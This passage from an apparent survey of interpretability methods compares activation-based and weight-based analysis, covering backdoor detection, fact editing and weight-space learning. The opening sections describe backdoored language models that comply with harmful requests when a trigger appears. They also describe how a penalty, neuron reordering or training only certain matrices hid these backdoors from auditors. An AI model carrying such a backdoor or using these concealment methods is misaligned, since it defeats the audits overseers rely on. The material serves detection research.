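The activation and output methods can find a backdoor only if it changes the model's activations or outputs on ordinary text, so the penalty hid it from them. The weight method missed the backdoor under the two other disguises. Subtracting weights makes sense only if matching neurons are in the same positions in both models, though an auditor could in principle undo the reordering by weight matching against the base model.

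Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, each with and without the penalty. In 11 of the 12 settings, the weight method with the J++-lens ranked a relevant word in the top ten. But each backdoor made up 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and a real attacker might hide one in a much larger and mostly harmless dataset. The attacker in the penalty test also knew which words the researchers would look for.

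A high rank shows that fine-tuning affected a subject, but not that the model has a backdoor. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers looked for it by checking how high refusal words ranked. They also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with a refusal as the answer to every harmful request. When they trained both models with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model.

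The same problem arose when they searched for the triggers. They looked for the words that pointed most strongly along the directions the reading matrices had become most sensitive to. A trigger word came first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked high in the controls. An auditor would still have to test each candidate in a prompt.

Looking for the best rank in any single layer is even less informative. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) applied a similar weight lens to LoRA updates, including three for the text game ALFWorld. For every update, most of the game's command words ranked first in some layer and direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues' main score partly avoids this problem by combining the rankings from many layers.

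### Training a model to describe the change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe its own fine-tuning. They made 4,660 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a different hidden topic behind a trigger. They then trained a single LoRA update that could be added to any of these versions to make it name its topic.

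In one comparison on 100 new versions, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5. The fine-tuned models' own answers, when asked directly, scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The update also worked with a kind of trigger that was not in its training data, scoring 4.58 or more. But an update trained to name hidden topics was almost useless for summarising news a model had learned, and vice versa. Training an update also requires thousands of fine-tuned models with known answers.

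A model can learn to describe activations too. Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Their models could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had added, even when the input text didn't mention them. They could do this without any training on fine-tuned models. In one example, a model revealed the secret word that another model was trying to make a player guess.

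The parts of a network whose weights differ most between two models are not necessarily the parts whose activations differ most. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a general Qwen model with one specialised in mathematics. It selected the 1 per cent of channels (single coordinates within a layer) whose weights differed most, and the 1 per cent whose activations differed most. The two selections overlapped by about 5 per cent. Random selections would overlap by about 1 per cent, so the two kinds of difference are somewhat related, but a large change in the weights is a poor guide to where the activations change.

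### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Suppose we want a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. It seems natural to find where the model stores "Seattle" and change the weights there. A method called causal tracing looks for that place through the activations:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
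2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens for "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations for one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If the probability after step 3 were 0.462, for example, restoring those activations would have recovered half of what the noise had removed. Meng and colleagues averaged such results over many facts to choose the layer for their editing method, ROME. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives the new answer.

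In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for each fact. They used GPT-J, an early language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it answered correctly. For each fact, they edited different layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose towards one.

The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success. The tracing result explained 1.6 per cent by itself, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13).

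ROME's edits nearly always worked, with average scores above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

An edit in one layer may override information from others. If three layers add 1, 3 and 0 to the score of "Seattle" in the residual stream, and the next-highest city scores 0, then subtracting 5 in any of them changes the answer, although tracing would point to the second. On this account, tracing shows where a model carries a fact, while editing requires only a place where a change can affect the output.

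### Later results on editing

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work found the same weak relationship in more models. Its method instead uses the gradients of the old and new answers to choose layers.

Tracing may also point to different layers for the same fact. In a few examples, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. A layer chosen from a single phrasing is therefore unlikely to be a reliable place to edit.

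In some models, however, tracing predicts which layers are good to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Two other ways of locating facts gave results very similar to tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method is unlikely to explain the difference. In Dream, editing also worked well in many layers that scored low in tracing.

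Even where tracing helps, the benefit can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 with images as well as text. Choosing layers by tracing, instead of always editing the last three, raised the score on a demanding test of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0, but the score fell from 19.8 to 17.4 on a matching test of whether the edit left other knowledge unchanged.

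A successful edit isn't strong evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) searched for the best possible edit to a model's activations at a given set of places. It found that the best edits at random places could work as well as training the whole model towards the desired behaviour.

Location may matter more when the goal is to remove knowledge thoroughly. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the parts of a model that supply a fact from later parts that turn it into an answer. Changing the later parts can stop the model from answering one kind of question while leaving the fact available for others. In the paper's experiments, edits to the parts that supply the fact held up better against new question formats and attempts to restore the lost knowledge by retraining. Finding these parts required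 a more detailed account of the mechanism than tracing provides.

Less evidence supports choosing an edit directly from the weights. The hand edit of emoticons using parameter decomposition worked, but it was a deliberately easy case in a small model.

### Summarising a whole network

A third use of weights is to treat whole networks as data. In weight-space learning, one network (the encoder) turns another network's weights into a short list of numbers. Researchers then use these numbers to try to predict properties of the second network, such as its accuracy or the task it learned. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes that this works without access to the original training data, which developers often keep private.

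An encoder that reads weights has to cope with parameter symmetries, since it may treat two copies of a network as different only because their neurons are in a different order. Another kind of encoder avoids this problem by feeding the network chosen inputs, called probes, and reading its responses. (These probes are inputs, unlike the small models that predict properties from activations.)

In *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) compared both kinds of description on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. They trained 1,000 networks on artificial languages and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and saved each network at nine points in training. A typical language contained strings such as "aabbbcdddd", with one more b, one fewer c and two more d's than a's. They rotated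 the digit images by a different angle for each network.

The encoders had to summarise each network in 16 numbers. A second network then tried to imitate the original using only this summary. Lower errors are better:

| Encoder | Ignores neuron order? | Error on languages | Error on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and spread of each layer's weights | Yes | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| All weights in one list | No | 0.045 | 0.024 |
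| Transformer that reads neurons in sequence | No | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet, designed around the symmetry | Yes | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probes | Yes | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Probes that depend on earlier responses | Yes | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Both probing methods beat every encoder that read weights. Adaptive probes have an advantage on the languages because feeding a network's own predictions back to it produces a complete string, which reveals the language. A fixed list of probes would have to include strings that fit many of the 216 possible languages. Herrmann and colleagues proved that for some collections of functions, adaptive probes can identify a function with exponentially fewer queries than fixed probes.

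The imitation test favours probing because it rewards a summary of behaviour. Probing also best predicted which language or rotation a network had learned. DWSNet was the most consistent at predicting other properties, such as a network's accuracy or how long it had trained. These properties may leave statistical traces in the weights but be hard to detect from a few responses.

An encoder that reads weights can distinguish networks that compute the same function by different algorithms, but probing cannot, because it studies only behaviour.

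Later work supported probing. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024), Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues found that even plain probing worked surprisingly well, and they improved it by training a small network to generate the probes. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes a method closer to reading weights. It multiplies a weight matrix by learned vectors and gives the results to an encoder.

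### How well can a network learn to read weights?

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, tested a model that reads weights on a harder question. Atkinson took a small image classifier, reset about 400,000 of its weights, and retrained them to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. Atkinson repeated this 60,000 times, then trained a transformer with 400 million parameters to identify the object from the retrained weights.

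At first, the correct object was among the reader's top ten guesses for 47 per cent of new networks. Adding copies with reordered neurons, up to 400 for each original, raised this to 86 per cent, and the first guess was right 71 per cent of the time. But when a network recognised two kinds of object, both were among the top ten guesses only 8 per cent of the time.

Atkinson then scrambled some neurons without moving their connections to match, which should have destroyed the network's behaviour. The reader still identified the original object far more often than chance, so it relied partly on simpler statistics. But its accuracy fell as Atkinson scrambled more layers, so it had also learned something about how the weights fit together.

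The results are more encouraging for LoRA updates, which are much smaller than whole models. Each update is the product of two matrices, and many pairs of matrices give the same product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts each update to a standard form that doesn't depend on the choice of pair. Its encoder could then predict what an update does and how well it performs without running the base model.

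A general-purpose language model has more trouble naming what it finds in raw weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, such a model worked out some structure from the weights, but it named a classifier's categories largely from its knowledge of public datasets. A plausible name is therefore weak evidence that the weights contain that information.

Reading weights can also take more work than it saves. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that researchers first have to build a collection of networks and train the encoder. Atkinson's reader was about 1,000 times the size of the retrained part it read, which would be impossible at the scale of the largest language models.

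### Activations and weights compared

The following table combines these results with those of earlier sections.

| | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Minder and colleagues detected narrow fine-tuning with ordinary web text, but an SAE trained on ordinary text represented a chat model's refusal direction poorly. | Zhong and Raghunathan needed no data to find the main directions of change, but Bushnaq and colleagues used about 13 billion tokens to decompose a small model. |
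| Computing cost | Minder and colleagues' averages required about 50,000 tokens per model, while training one SAE on a small Qwen model took 400 million. | Comparing a model with its base takes two matrix decompositions per layer, but Atkinson had to train 60,000 networks to teach another to read them. |
| Coverage of untested inputs | Petrowitsch and colleagues could hide a backdoor by removing its traces from prompts without the trigger. | The same backdoor remained visible, but reordering neurons or training only the reading matrices hid it. |
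| Ease of naming what is found | In Minder and colleagues' tests, 20 to 80 per cent of the top words were relevant, but the label "living rooms" proved too broad for an SAE feature that missed the French phrase. | WeightLens described 25 to 59 per cent of transcoder features, and Petrowitsch and colleagues named weight differences best with a lens fitted to text. |
| Comparability between networks | Lee and Kondor transferred a sentiment probe from Qwen to Mistral with almost no loss, though a jailbreaking probe transferred poorly. | Subtraction works for a model and its fine-tuned version, but Li and Shen needed data to align large models from separate training runs. |
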